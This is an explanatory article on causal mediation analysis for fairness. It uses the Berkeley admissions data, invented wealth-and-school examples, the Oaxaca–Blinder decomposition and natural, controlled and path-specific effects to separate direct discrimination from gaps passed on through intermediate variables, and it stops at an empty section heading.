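# Mediation analysis in fairness: separating direct discrimination from effects passed on through family wealth, schooling and other intermediate variables

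## What a mediator is, and what partialling it out does

Mediation analysis is a set of statistical methods for splitting the effect of one thing on another into the parts that travel by different routes. Fairness researchers apply it to gaps between two groups in exam results, wages, loans or university admissions. Part of a gap may come from how the decision-maker treats group membership, and part from things that group membership has already affected, such as a family's wealth or the school a child attended. A single figure for the gap combines these parts, although they call for different remedies. Retraining a prejudiced admissions committee, for example, would not improve applicants' schools. Researchers use mediation analysis to try to estimate each part separately, so that people can argue about which parts are unfair and engineers who build automated decision rules can try to remove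 the unfair ones.

Psychologists, economists and epidemiologists developed these methods largely separately, and computer scientists later applied them to algorithms. These fields share a few terms. The *sensitive attribute*, written A, is the group membership whose influence is in question, such as race or sex. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, point out that the term "protected groups" is misleading because every person has a race and a sex. The *outcome*, written Y, is what differs between the groups. A *mediator* is a variable that A affects and that in turn affects Y.

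### The Berkeley admissions case

For the autumn of 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, received 12,763 complete applications for graduate study, 8,442 from men and 4,321 from women. It admitted about 44 percent of the men and 35 percent of the women. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell calculated in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975) that the university would have admitted 277 more women if both sexes had had the same chance of admission. Chance alone would almost never produce a shortfall that large.

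Berkeley admitted 277 fewer women than expected. Its departments choose their own students, so Bickel and colleagues looked for the departments responsible. Of the 85 they could test, four had admitted significantly fewer women than expected, 26 fewer in all, and six had admitted significantly fewer men, 64 fewer in all. The shortfall of women in those four departments was too small to explain the campus-wide figure.

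The puzzle arises because men and women applied to different departments, some of which are much harder to enter than others. Women made up almost two-thirds of the applicants to English and 2 percent of the applicants to mechanical engineering. On the whole, women applied in greater numbers to departments where places were scarce. The paper illustrates this with two invented departments. "Machismatics" receives applications from 400 men and 200 women and admits half of each. "Social warfare" receives applications from 150 men and 450 women and admits a third of each. Neither department treats the sexes differently, yet together they admit 45 percent of the men and 38 percent of the women.

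To allow for this, the authors multiplied each department's overall admission rate by the number of women who had applied there, and added the results. This gave an expected total of about 1,433 women admitted. Berkeley admitted 1,493, which was 60 more than expected.

The six largest departments, which took 4,526 of the applications, show the pattern at a glance.

| Department | Women among applicants | Men admitted | Women admitted |
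|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 62% | 82% |
| B | 4% | 63% | 68% |
| C | 65% | 37% | 34% |
| D | 47% | 33% | 35% |
| E | 67% | 28% | 24% |
| F | 48% | 6% | 7% |

Together, these six departments admitted about 44.5 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, recalculated both rates as if men and women had applied to the departments in the same proportions. The adjusted rates are 39 percent for men and 43 percent for women.

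In the Berkeley case, sex is the sensitive attribute, admission is the outcome and choice of department is the mediator. A *causal diagram* shows such assumptions as arrows from causes to effects. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's diagram of the case has arrows from sex to department, from department to admission, and from sex directly to admission. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann write the same structure as two equations. In the notation used above, D = f(A) means that department depends on sex, and Y = g(A, D) means that admission depends on both sex and department. (They present the diagram to criticize it, because they do not think sex can be separated from its social consequences.) When Freedman and his co-authors gave both sexes the same distribution across departments, they in effect held D fixed and examined the effect of sex through the direct arrow.

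A mediator is easy to confuse with a *confounder*, which is a variable that affects two others and so makes them correlate without either causing the other. Training in mathematics is a plausible confounder at Berkeley, since it affects which departments a student can apply to and may also affect whether a department admits the student. Mediators and confounders look alike in a spreadsheet because both correlate with the variables on either side of them. Telling them apart requires knowledge of the world about which variable causes which. Adjusting for a confounder removes a distortion, but adjusting for a mediator removes part of the effect under study.

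The Berkeley figures make it very hard to believe that committees turning women away produced the overall gap, but they are weaker evidence that the committees were fair. Bickel and colleagues had to assume that the men and women applying in a given field were equally well qualified. They had no practical way to test this assumption, and they conceded that it was false in its widest sense. If the few women who applied to an engineering department were better qualified than the men, equal admission rates there would hide discrimination.

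The authors also distinguished "bias" from "discrimination", which people often confuse. By "bias" they meant an association between sex and the decision that chance is unlikely to explain, and by "discrimination" a decision influenced by the applicant's sex when sex is immaterial to the qualifications for entry. They found the committees "quite fair on the whole" and traced the gap to earlier in life, writing that "women are shunted by their socialization and education" towards crowded and poorly funded fields. This claim concerns the arrow from sex to department. It doesn't settle whether a gap that arises through applicants' choice of department is acceptable.

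### An example with known answers

Nobody knows the true equations behind the Berkeley decisions, which makes the case a poor place to check a method. An invented example is better for that. Suppose that half of a population belongs to group 1 (A = 1) and half to group 0 (A = 0), and that membership is independent of everything else, as if a coin toss had settled it. Each person has a level of family wealth W, a school of quality S and an exam score Y:

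- W = −1·A + e1
- S = 0.5·W − 0.2·A + e2
- Y = 2·W + 4·S − 1·A + e3

The e terms are independent errors with mean zero, and they represent everything else that makes people differ. The variance of e1 is 1 and that of e2 is 0.75, so wealth and school quality each have a standard deviation of 1 within each group.

Families in group 1 are on average one standard deviation poorer than families in group 0. An extra unit of wealth gets a child into a school that is half a unit better. But a child in group 1 attends a school 0.2 units worse than that of an equally wealthy child in group 0, perhaps because better schools turn away some children in group 1. With school quality held fixed, an extra unit of wealth adds 2 points to a child's exam score, perhaps through private tutoring. With wealth held fixed, an extra unit of school quality adds 4 points. A child in group 1 scores 1 point lower than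 a child in group 0 with the same wealth and the same school, possibly because the examiner is biased.

Because every relation here is linear and the effects are additive, the effect along each route is the product of the numbers on its arrows.

| Route from group to exam score | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | −1 | −1 |
| Through wealth alone | −1 × 2 | −2 |
| Through school alone | −0.2 × 4 | −0.8 |
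| Through wealth and then school | −1 × 0.5 × 4 | −2 |
| All routes | | −5.8 |

The averages give the same result. Group 1 is, on average, 1 unit lower in wealth and 0.7 lower in school quality, and 2 × (−1) + 4 × (−0.7) − 1 = −5.8.

An analyst who has the data but not the equations would usually run a regression, which finds the weights that best predict the score from a chosen set of variables. The weight on A depends on which other variables are in the set. It is −5.8 when A is alone, −1.8 when wealth is added, and −1 when wealth and school are both included. The −1.8 comes from substituting the equation for school into the equation for the score, which gives Y = 2W + 4(0.5W − 0.2A + e2) − A + e3, or 4W − 1.8A plus errors. The weight on wealth is now 4 instead of 2 because it includes the effect of the better schooling that wealth buys.

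All three numbers are correct, but for different questions. The figure −5.8 is the total gap between the groups. The figure −1.8 is the average gap between two children from different groups whose families are equally wealthy, and it includes both the direct route and the route through school alone. The figure −1 is the gap between two such children who also have the same school.

Carnegie Mellon's *Explaining, and Explaining Away, Inequality* (2022), a set of lecture notes, works through the same choice for the income gap between men and women. If nothing in the diagram affects sex, an analyst can estimate the total effect of sex on income by controlling for nothing. Controlling for hours worked and occupation gives something closer to unequal pay for the same job, but leaves out any sexism that influences hours and occupation. An analyst who doesn't say which of these they want to measure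 can end up explaining inequality away.

Many researchers don't say why they control for a variable. In *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities*, Nuru-Jeter, Michaels and colleagues (2018) reviewed four years of empirical articles in the *American Journal of Epidemiology*. Of 836 studies, 515 controlled for race, socioeconomic position or both, and only about a third of those gave an explicit reason.

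If the two groups went to equally good schools but stayed unequal in wealth, the remaining gap, calculated from the table, would be −3, which is the direct route plus the route through wealth alone. A regression that controls for school but not wealth instead gives −2.3, which is not the sum of any set of routes. This estimate is wrong because wealth, besides mediating between group and score, affects both school and score and so confounds the relation between those two.

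Jackson and VanderWeele (2017) faced this problem in *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities*, where they used real data from a long-running American survey to compare the hourly wages of black and white men in their early forties. The gap in log wages was −0.41, meaning black men earned roughly a third less. Controlling for the family's socioeconomic status in childhood reduced the gap to −0.30, and adding scores from a test taken in youth reduced it to −0.11. These three gaps follow the same steps as −5.8, −1.8 and −1.

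They then asked what would happen if test scores alone became equal across the races while childhood circumstances stayed as they were. Their formula starts with the gap that remains after both controls, then adds back the part that childhood status accounts for through routes other than test scores. In the invented example, controlling for wealth closes 4 points of the gap, and half of wealth's effect (2 of the 4 points per unit) doesn't run through the school. The formula therefore adds back 2 points, widening the remaining gap from −1 to −3, which is the correct answer. For the American men the estimate was −0.14, but it is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.10.

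In the invented example, however, group membership causes lower wealth, whereas Jackson and VanderWeele trace both race and childhood poverty back to a shared history of slavery and segregation. In their account, childhood poverty is therefore not a mediator of race. The regressions come out the same either way, so readers need the causal diagram to know what the coefficients mean.

### Two operations with one name

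People use "partialling out the mediators" to describe what was done to wealth and school in these regressions, but they also use it to describe nearly the opposite.

In one use, partialling out means holding the mediators fixed to see what association remains between the attribute and the outcome. The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem shows how a regression does this. We first predict A from wealth and school and keep the *residuals*, the part of group membership that wealth and school don't predict. We then regress the exam score on those residuals. The coefficient is −1, the same as in the full regression. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that it is crucial to remove the part predicted by the mediators from the variable of interest, but that doing the same to the outcome doesn't change the coefficient. *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020) traces the result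 in statistics to Yule in 1907 and stresses that it is pure linear algebra, with no assumption about how the data arose. The theorem therefore holds even when the causal diagram is wrong, and it can't establish that a coefficient is a causal effect.

In the other use, the analyst regresses the mediators on the attribute and keeps the residuals of the *mediators*, which removes the group differences from them. In the example, this raises everyone in group 1 by 1 unit of wealth and 0.7 units of school quality relative to group 0, so that the two groups have the same averages on both. Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit for fairness in machine learning, includes a tool for this. According to its *Preprocessing* guide, the tool fits a linear regression of the other columns on the sensitive one, replaces those columns with the residuals and drops the sensitive column. *Learning fair and interpretable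 representations via linear orthogonalization* proposes a geometric method with the same aim.

Holding the mediators fixed splits the 5.8-point gap in exam scores without changing the data. It leaves a gap of 1 point between people who are alike in wealth and school, and assigns the other 4.8 points to the mediators. Stripping the mediators changes the wealth and school columns. A model that predicts exam scores from the stripped columns alone then gives both groups the same average prediction. If we dropped only the column for A and left wealth and school as they were, the predictions would still differ by about 5 points. Neither operation changes the gap in actual scores.

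The contrast is clearer in a regression that includes A. With the original wealth and school variables, the coefficient on A is −1. With the stripped ones it is −5.8, because they no longer carry any group difference and the coefficient on A captures the whole gap. The phrase "the effect of group after partialling out the mediators" could refer to either number.

Suppose two children, one from each group, have identical records with W = 0 and S = 0. With the mediators held fixed, the expected score of the child in group 1 is 1 point lower. A model trained on stripped data predicts a score 4.8 points *higher* for her than for the other child, because she now counts as 1 unit wealthier and 0.7 units better schooled. In effect, the model compares each child with the average of her own group. Some people will see this as fair compensation for a worse start, and others as unequal treatment of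 equal records. Stripping the data removes all four routes from the predictions at once, so it can't keep a route that somebody considers legitimate.

Partialling out also removes only linear dependence on the sensitive attribute. Fairlearn's guide warns that columns with no correlation left may still depend on the attribute in other ways, and recommends the tool mainly for linear models. For instance, if wealth varied more widely in one group than in the other, partialling out would equalise the group averages but leave the difference in spread, which a flexible model could detect.

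### Baron and Kenny, and the economists' split

For decades, most people who did mediation analysis followed a method that the psychologists Reuben Baron and David Kenny published in 1986. Evidence for Action's *Unveiling Causal Mechanisms Through Mediation Analysis* describes its core as two regressions, one without the mediator to estimate the total effect and one with it to estimate the direct effect. Subtracting the direct effect from the total effect gives the indirect effect. In the example, the total effect is −5.8 and the direct effect is −1, so the indirect effect is −4.8, the sum of the three routes that pass through wealth or school. With wealth as the only mediator, the indirect effect is −4. Multiplication gives the same result, because group 1 has 1 unit less wealth and each unit of wealth adds 4 points, including its effect through schooling.

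Evidence for Action also lists the conditions the recipe needs. There must be no uncontrolled confounding between mediator and outcome, the condition that failed when school was the only control. The attribute and the mediator must not interact, so a better school must improve the outcome equally for both groups. The effects must also be differences on a linear scale. The example meets these conditions because its equations were written that way, but an analyst working with data on real people has to argue for each one.

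Economists and demographers arrived at similar methods by a different route, mostly without causal diagrams. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa showed how to divide the difference between two groups' rates into a part due to their composition and a part due to different rates within each category. In the six Berkeley departments, the raw gap in admission rates is about 14 points in favour of men. If both sexes had applied to the departments in the same proportions, the gap would be about 4 points in favour of women. Composition, meaning who applied where, therefore accounts for about 18 points, more than the whole raw gap.

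*Male-Female Wage Differentials in Urban Labor Markets* (Oaxaca, 1973) and *Wage Discrimination* (Blinder, 1973) used regressions to do this for wages. The Oaxaca–Blinder split multiplies the difference between the groups' averages for each characteristic by that characteristic's coefficient, then adds up the products. Economists call the sum the "explained" part and the rest of the gap the "unexplained" part. In the example, the explained part is (−1 × 2) + (−0.7 × 4) = −4.8, and the unexplained part is −1.

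So all three traditions can yield the same numbers. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), which applies both splits to changes in how exposed jobs are to AI, notes that Oaxaca and Blinder's explained part would closely match Kitagawa's composition effect if the regression had a separate indicator for every category. *Gender Differences in Wage Expectations* (2020) states that, in mediation terms, the explained part estimates the indirect effect and the unexplained part the direct effect, provided that both group membership and the characteristics are exogenous. This roughly means that no hidden common cause ties them to the outcome. The condition is demanding, and someone who only wants to describe a wage gap can run the split without considering it.

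When the coefficients differ between groups, the split between explained and unexplained also depends on which group's coefficients are used, and there is no arithmetical reason to prefer either. Suppose a unit of school quality were worth 5 points to group 1 and still 4 to group 0. The gap would grow to −6.5. With group 0's coefficients, −4.8 of it is explained and −1.7 is not. With group 1's coefficients, −5.5 is explained and −1 is not.

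Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, show that the choice of reference group can reverse the conclusion. They decomposed the difference in hospital mortality between male and female intensive-care patients in 139 subsets of one dataset. Among patients with a moderately raised heart rate, men's mortality was 3.5 percentage points higher. With women as the reference group, the patients' condition on admission explained 2.1 points of that difference. With men as the reference group, it explained −0.7 points, which would suggest that men arrived in slightly better condition, but the estimate was too close to zero to be sure of its sign.

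At least one component changed sign in 27 of the 139 subsets with ordinary linear regression, but the reversal was statistically significant at the 5 percent level in only 2, so most of these reversals may well be noise. When a large pretrained model replaced the regression, there were 76 reversals, 19 of them significant, so better prediction evidently doesn't solve the problem. Quintero and colleagues advise analysts to report both versions.

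### Why "explained" does not mean fair

In the example, 83 percent of the gap is "explained", meaning that this share is statistically attributable to differences between the groups in characteristics that predict the outcome. The calculation doesn't take into account how those differences arose, so it doesn't show that only the remaining 17 percent is unfair, though people often draw this kind of conclusion from wage gaps.

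The 0.8 points that run through school alone arise because children in group 1 attend worse schools than equally wealthy children in group 0. If head teachers cause this by turning group 1 children away because of their group, that is discrimination just as clearly as bias by the examiner would be. The Oaxaca–Blinder split still counts these points as explained, because the discrimination happened before the exam. That is appropriate for an investigation of the examiner, who is responsible for only 1 point, but it would be badly wrong as a judgement of how the society treats group 1.

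The unexplained part is also mixed, because it includes the effect of every relevant difference that the analyst failed to measure, along with any discrimination. Oaxaca, in *The challenge of measuring labor market discrimination against women*, starts from the idea that discrimination is the wage gap that remains between men and women with the same relevant qualifications, and immediately faces the question of whether people can agree on which qualifications are relevant.

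*Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (2022) makes that judgement part of its definitions. It defines bias as a direct causal effect that people consider unjustified, and holds that no data can determine whether an effect is justified. In its example, gender affects researchers' productivity, which then affects who gets a faculty post. The paper treats the first effect as unjustified and the second as justified. Under this definition the hiring committee shows no bias, but the resulting gender difference in who holds the posts is still unfair because it stems from the unjustified effect on productivity.

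Blinder saw the difficulty at the start. He estimated a structural wage equation, which takes variables such as schooling and occupation as given, and a reduced-form equation, which instead uses the circumstances that preceded them. The two had very different implications for the same wage gaps. Using both, he attributed 70 percent of the gap between white and black men, and all of the gap between white men and white women, to discrimination of some kind, including discrimination that affects people before they apply for a job.

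## Defining direct, indirect and path-specific effects

In the wealth-and-school example, every child in group 1 loses 1 point through the direct route, whatever school she attends, so a single regression coefficient could represent the direct effect. An admissions committee might instead treat the two groups alike when applicants come from ordinary schools, but mark down group 1 applicants from selective schools because it suspects that those schools lowered their standards for them. The direct effect of group membership then depends on the school, so the attribute and the mediator interact, which Baron and Kenny's method does not allow.

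Suppose that school type, written M, is the only mediator, that the two groups are equally large and that there are no confounders. A university admits applicants at these rates:

| | Share at selective schools | Admitted from selective schools | Admitted from ordinary schools | Admitted overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 60% | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.38 |
| Group 1 | 30% | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.23 |

The last column gives each group's average admission rate, weighted by the share of its members at each school. For group 0, this is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.38. Moving from group 0 to group 1 lowers the chance of admission by 0.15.

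An analyst who regresses admission on group and school type, as in the earlier examples, gets a coefficient of −0.088 on group. It averages the −0.2 difference at selective schools and the zero difference at ordinary ones, with weights that depend on the mix of groups within each school type. If group 1 made up only a tenth of the applicants, the same regression would give −0.065, even with no change in the committee's behaviour. Adding an interaction term for group and school type recovers both differences exactly, but the analyst then has two direct effects and no rule for combining them.

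### Nested counterfactuals

It is better to define the direct effect before choosing a regression. Let M(a) be the school a person would attend if their group were a, and let Y(a, m) be their outcome if their group were a and their school were m. The *nested counterfactual* Y(a, M(a′)) is then their outcome if their group were a but their school were the one they would have attended as a member of group a′. For example, Y(1, M(0)) is the outcome for an applicant whom the committee treats as a member of group 1 but who went to the school he would have attended as a member of group 0, a combination nobody can observe.

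With E for the average over the population, the main effects are:

| Effect | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))] | 0.23 − 0.38 = −0.15 |
| Controlled direct effect at m | E[Y(1, m)] − E[Y(0, m)] | −0.2 at selective schools, 0 at ordinary ones |
| Natural direct effect | E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))] | 0.26 − 0.38 = −0.12 |
| Natural indirect effect | E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))] | 0.29 − 0.38 = −0.09 |

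The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland had worked out the essential ideas by 1992. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) expressed them with causal diagrams and extended them to any chosen set of paths.

The 0.26 in the table combines group 1's admission rates with group 0's schools: 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.2. The 0.29 does the opposite, 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2. Such substitutions are valid only under strong conditions, one of which is that no hidden factor affects both a person's school and their chance of admission. When the conditions hold, the natural direct effect is a weighted average of the controlled ones:

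NDE = Σ [E(Y | A = 1, m) − E(Y | A = 0, m)] × P(m | A = 0)

The sum runs over the values of m. Here it is −0.2 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.4 = −0.12. The weights 0.6 and 0.4 are the shares of group 0 at each type of school, so they have a clear meaning, unlike the regression's weights.

Controlled and natural direct effects are useful for different decisions. If the government made every school ordinary and the committee kept its habits, the gap would vanish, because the committee treats the groups alike at ordinary schools. If every school became selective instead, the gap would be 0.2, wider than it is now. These two gaps are the controlled direct effects. The natural direct effect instead measures the effect of the committee's bias while people go on attending different schools.

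Pearl illustrates the difference between natural and controlled direct effects with a drug that works only in combination with aspirin, and a patient who takes aspirin only when he is on the drug. The natural direct effect holds his aspirin at the amount he takes without the drug, which is none, so the drug does nothing for him and the effect is zero. The controlled direct effect at a positive dose of aspirin is not zero, because the drug would then work.

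The indirect effect has no controlled version, because an analyst can block the route through schools by fixing the school, but a direct arrow has no intermediate variable to fix. The natural indirect effect instead keeps the person's group at its starting value and changes only the school, to the one they would have attended as a member of the other group. In Pearl's hiring example, if a law forbade employers to ask about an applicant's sex and they had no other way to learn it, any remaining difference in hiring would come from the indirect effect.

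Pearl also connects the natural direct effect to a 1996 ruling by a US appeals court. The court held that the central question in an employment discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race, age, sex or religion "and everything else had been the same". Pearl takes "everything else" to mean the qualifications the person would have had without the change. Applied to hiring, his formula gives how much men's hiring rate would change if employers treated men's applications as though they came from women.

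### The direction of the change

A court would normally hear from a woman, or from a member of group 1, and ask how she would have fared in the other group, which reverses the direction of the change. In the school example, treating group 1 applicants as members of group 0 while leaving their schools alone raises their admission rate from 0.23 to 0.29. The direct effect is therefore +0.06 in this direction and −0.12 in the other, even though the committee behaves the same way in both cases. The sizes differ because the committee marks down group 1 applicants only if they come from selective schools, and 30 percent of group 1 come from such schools, compared with 60 percent of group 0.

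This asymmetry makes it impossible to give a single figure for the direct share of the gap. Pearl proved that the total effect always equals the direct effect of a change minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, and also the indirect effect of the change minus the direct effect of the reverse change. In the example, moving group 1 applicants to group 0's schools while the committee goes on treating them as group 1 would raise their rate from 0.23 to 0.26. So the two versions are:

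- −0.12 − 0.03 = −0.15, where the direct share is 80 percent
- −0.09 − 0.06 = −0.15, where the direct share is 40 percent

Both decompositions are exact. But adding the two natural effects of moving from group 0 to group 1 gives −0.12 − 0.09 = −0.21, which is larger in size than the gap. Economists who use the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition face the same choice when they pick a reference group. The "unexplained" part of this gap is −0.06 with group 0's admission rates as the reference and −0.12 with group 1's.

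Some researchers remove the ambiguity by choosing one definition. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026), a study of credit decisions, measures the indirect effect with the attribute held at 1, as E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(1, M(0))]. The direct and indirect effects then always add up to the total effect. In the school example, this convention gives a direct effect of −0.12 and an indirect effect of −0.03, so the direct share is 80 percent. A university defending itself in court could choose another, equally legitimate convention and report a direct share of 40 percent.

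The philosopher of science Naftali Weinberger argues in *Path-Specific Effects* that the trouble lies in thinking of these effects as contributions from separate paths. When the attribute and the mediator interact, he says, the attribute has no single direct effect on the outcome that holds regardless of the mediator. We can still say how a particular change in the attribute would affect the outcome if only the direct path transmitted it. To do so, we keep the mediator at its value before the change, so the definition of the effect includes the attribute's starting value.

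Weinberger calls the −0.12 a "sufficient" direct effect because it is the effect the direct path would have by itself. The "necessary" direct effect, here −0.06, is the part of the total effect that would disappear if we removed the direct path and left the other in place. The total effect is always the sufficient effect of one path plus the necessary effect of the other.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that everyone in group 0 attends a selective school, everyone in group 1 attends an ordinary one, and the university admits only applicants who belong to group 0 *and* come from a selective school. It then admits all of group 0 and none of group 1. Starting from group 0, changing either group or school alone is enough to get an applicant rejected. Each sufficient effect is therefore −1, and adding them would count the same rejection twice. Starting from group 1, neither change alone gets anybody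 in, so both necessary effects are zero. The direct path accounts for all of the gap or none of it, depending on where we start, so trying to find its "true" share seems hopeless.

Plečko (2024), in *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis*, partly remedies this by measuring both effects from the same starting point and reporting their interaction as a third term, building on a result by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele. The interaction is the direct effect with the mediator at M(1) minus the direct effect with the mediator at M(0). In the school example it is −0.06 − (−0.12) = +0.06, and the three terms add up to the total effect, −0.12 − 0.09 + 0.06 = −0.15. Plečko then tests whether the interaction differs significantly from zero and, if it doesn't, uses the simpler two-part split.

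Reporting the interaction separately is more transparent than including it in one of the other effects, but the analyst still has to choose a starting point. Starting from group 1, treating applicants as group 0 gains 0.06, giving them group 0's schools gains 0.03, and doing both gains another 0.06, for a total of 0.15. A reformer would want to know about the last 0.06 because it requires both an unbiased committee and better schooling. An analyst who starts from group 0 and reports −0.12, −0.09 and +0.06 describes the same situation, but the reformer would have to calculate these gains from the figures.

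The preprint *Causal Mediation* goes further and argues that analysts should stop trying to decompose total effects. Its reasons are that there is no unique way to do so outside linear models, and that a clearly stated research question already determines which effect matters. That seems right for many practical purposes. Someone considering a rule that would make the committee treat group 1 applicants like group 0 applicants needs to know the effect, 0.06, and not its share of the total. But people arguing about a gap often want to know how much of it is the committee's fault, even though that question has more than one answer.

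In *Path-Specific Discrimination*, Weinberger (2022) applies the argument to race and also asks whether discrimination is linked to paths or to path-specific effects. In the extreme case, the university uses group membership, so there is a direct arrow from group to admission. But the direct effect is zero for a rejected applicant from group 1 who would have been rejected anyway because of her school. The university discriminated against her if discrimination consists in the existence of the path, but if it consists in the effect, the university did not, at least by the test in the court's ruling.

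Averages can also hide effects along a path. If a committee rejects some applicants because of their group and admits equally many others for the same reason, the average direct effect of group membership on admission is zero. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) observes that most work on causal fairness measures such averages, and tries instead to bound the harm that each path does to individuals.

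### Several mediators

With one mediator, there are two routes to separate, but the wealth-and-school example has four because wealth affects the exam score both directly and through the school. A *path-specific effect* is the effect of the attribute along some of these routes, with the others blocked. Pearl's method is to change the inputs to each equation separately. The variable at the head of an arrow receives the changed value of the variable at its tail if the arrow is on a chosen path. Otherwise, it receives the value the tail variable would have had without the change.

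In the same nested notation, the exam score becomes Y(a₁, W(a₂), S(a₃, W(a₄))), with one slot for each route. Setting a slot to 1 sends the change along that route, and setting it to 0 blocks it. The effect along the routes set to 1 is the average of this score minus the average of Y(0, W(0), S(0, W(0))), in which every route is blocked.

| Routes left open | Counterfactual score | Effect in points |
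|---|---|---|
| Direct | Y(1, W(0), S(0, W(0))) | −1 |
| All paths through wealth | Y(0, W(1), S(0, W(1))) | −4 |
| School apart from wealth | Y(0, W(0), S(1, W(0))) | −0.8 |
| Wealth and then school only | Y(0, W(0), S(0, W(1))) | −2 |

For the second row, we make the family 1 unit poorer and let school quality change as a result, but have both the school and the examiner treat the child as a member of group 0. School quality falls by 0.5, and the score changes by 2 × (−1) + 4 × (−0.5) = −4. The first three rows cover every route once, and their effects add up to the total of −5.8.

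The last row gives the same child two levels of family wealth at once, a lower one for getting into a school and a higher one for paying a tutor. The effect is −2, which we can compute only because we wrote the equations ourselves. Pearl showed that an effect of this kind cannot in general be determined from data, even when there is no hidden confounding.

With these four routes, "the effect of the school" is ambiguous even in a linear model. It is −0.8 if it includes only the route that avoids wealth, and −2.8 if it includes every route through the school. The effect of wealth is likewise −2 or −4, depending on whether it includes the route through both wealth and the school. The indirect effect of −4.8 is the sum of −4 and −0.8, or of −2 and −2.8, but adding −4 and −2.8 counts the shared route twice. Two analysts could agree about every equation and still report very different figures for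 the importance of schools, so they need to name the routes they include.

Interaction adds to this difficulty. *Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts* (2025), which considers four mediators, points out that path-specific effects measured one at a time from a common baseline are not mutually exclusive and do not sum to the total effect. An analyst who wants a sum can open the paths one after another and record the change at each step. These changes add up by construction, but the size of each may depend on which paths were already open, and even four paths can be opened in 24 orders.

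### Observed gaps and the causal explanation formula

The discussion so far has covered only the effect of the attribute, assuming that nothing else links it to the outcome. Observed gaps often reflect other links too. For example, patients on chemotherapy die at higher rates than other patients, partly because severe illness leads to both chemotherapy and death. Plečko uses this case to distinguish explaining an effect from explaining an association. People who complain about a gap between two groups have usually seen an association, so a method that covers only effects may leave part of the gap unexplained.

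Zhang and Bareinboim (2017), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, therefore split the observed gap, E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0], into direct, indirect and *spurious* parts. They call the result the causal explanation formula. It is easiest to follow as a walk from the average outcome of group 0 to that of group 1:

1. Start with the people in group 0 as they are. Their average outcome is E[Y | A = 0].
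2. Replace them with the people who are actually in group 1, but suppose that these people had belonged to group 0 all along. Their average is E[Y(0) | A = 1]. Any change from the previous step is the spurious effect, because the attribute has the same value in both steps and only the people differ.
3. Give these people the mediators they have as members of group 1, while the decision-maker still treats them as group 0. Their average is E[Y(0, M(1)) | A = 1], and the change is the indirect effect.
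4. Let the decision-maker treat them as group 1 too. This gives E[Y | A = 1], and the change is the direct effect.

Each step begins where the last one ended, so the steps add up to the observed gap whatever form the equations take. Zhang and Bareinboim write the final step as minus the direct effect of the reverse change. That direct effect is what group 1 would gain if the decision-maker treated its members as group 0.

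Their main example is a company that a rejected applicant sues for religious discrimination. The company hires only people with higher education, and in this fictional society education makes people less religious. Education therefore affects both religion and hiring, which makes it a confounder. In a simulation, the hiring gap between believers and non-believers is −1, the largest possible, meaning that the company hired every non-believer and no believer. The total, direct and indirect effects are zero or close to it, and the spurious effect is −1. An expert who looked only at the causal effects could not explain the gap.

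A small gap in hiring rates can also mislead. In another of their simulations, the observed gap is less than 0.01 because the indirect effect almost exactly offsets a direct effect of about −0.81. A court that looked only at the hiring rates would miss the direct effect.

When the equations are linear, the direct, indirect and spurious effects are products and sums of regression coefficients, and the order of the steps makes no difference. In the wealth-and-school example, the sizes of these effects depend heavily on which causal arrows are assumed. The example assumes that group membership lowers family wealth, so the indirect effect is −4.8 and the spurious effect is zero. If a shared history had instead produced both group membership and family wealth, as in Jackson and VanderWeele's account of race and childhood poverty, wealth would be a confounder. The 4 points that run through wealth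 would then be spurious, the indirect effect would shrink to −0.8 and the total causal effect would be −1.8 instead of −5.8.

In the formula, "spurious" means only that the association doesn't come from the attribute. The word can mislead, because to most readers it suggests that a difference isn't real or isn't anybody's fault. Yet Zhang and Bareinboim speak of "spurious discrimination", and count redlining, in which banks or insurers refuse service to certain neighbourhoods, among the practices that work through confounders.

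The order of the steps matters again when there is interaction. Without confounders, the sequence described above gives −0.09 for the indirect part and −0.06 for the direct part in the school example. Zhang and Bareinboim also derive a second version of the formula, which starts with the direct effect on group 0 and gives −0.12 for the direct part and −0.03 for the indirect part. The causal explanation formula therefore does not settle whether the direct share is 40 or 80 percent. Plečko's approach of measuring from a common starting point and reporting interactions separately also works here, with an extra term for the interaction between the causal and spurious parts.

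This affects how people can use the formula to choose policies. Zhang and Bareinboim predict the gap that would remain after a reform by deleting the term for the path that the reform closes. In one invented hiring model, the gap of 0.352 consists of a spurious effect of 0.231, an indirect effect of 0.046 and a direct effect of 0.075. They conclude that removing the spurious effect would reduce the gap most, to 0.121.

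In the school example, deleting the indirect term of −0.09 gives a predicted remaining gap of −0.06. This is correct if the reform lowers group 0's attendance at selective schools to 30 percent. If it instead raises group 1's attendance to 60 percent, the committee marks down twice as many people as before and the remaining gap is −0.12. Both reforms close the path through schools, but most people would prefer the second, for which the prediction is wrong. Deleting a term is therefore safe only if the analyst checks which reform it describes.

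### The standard fairness model

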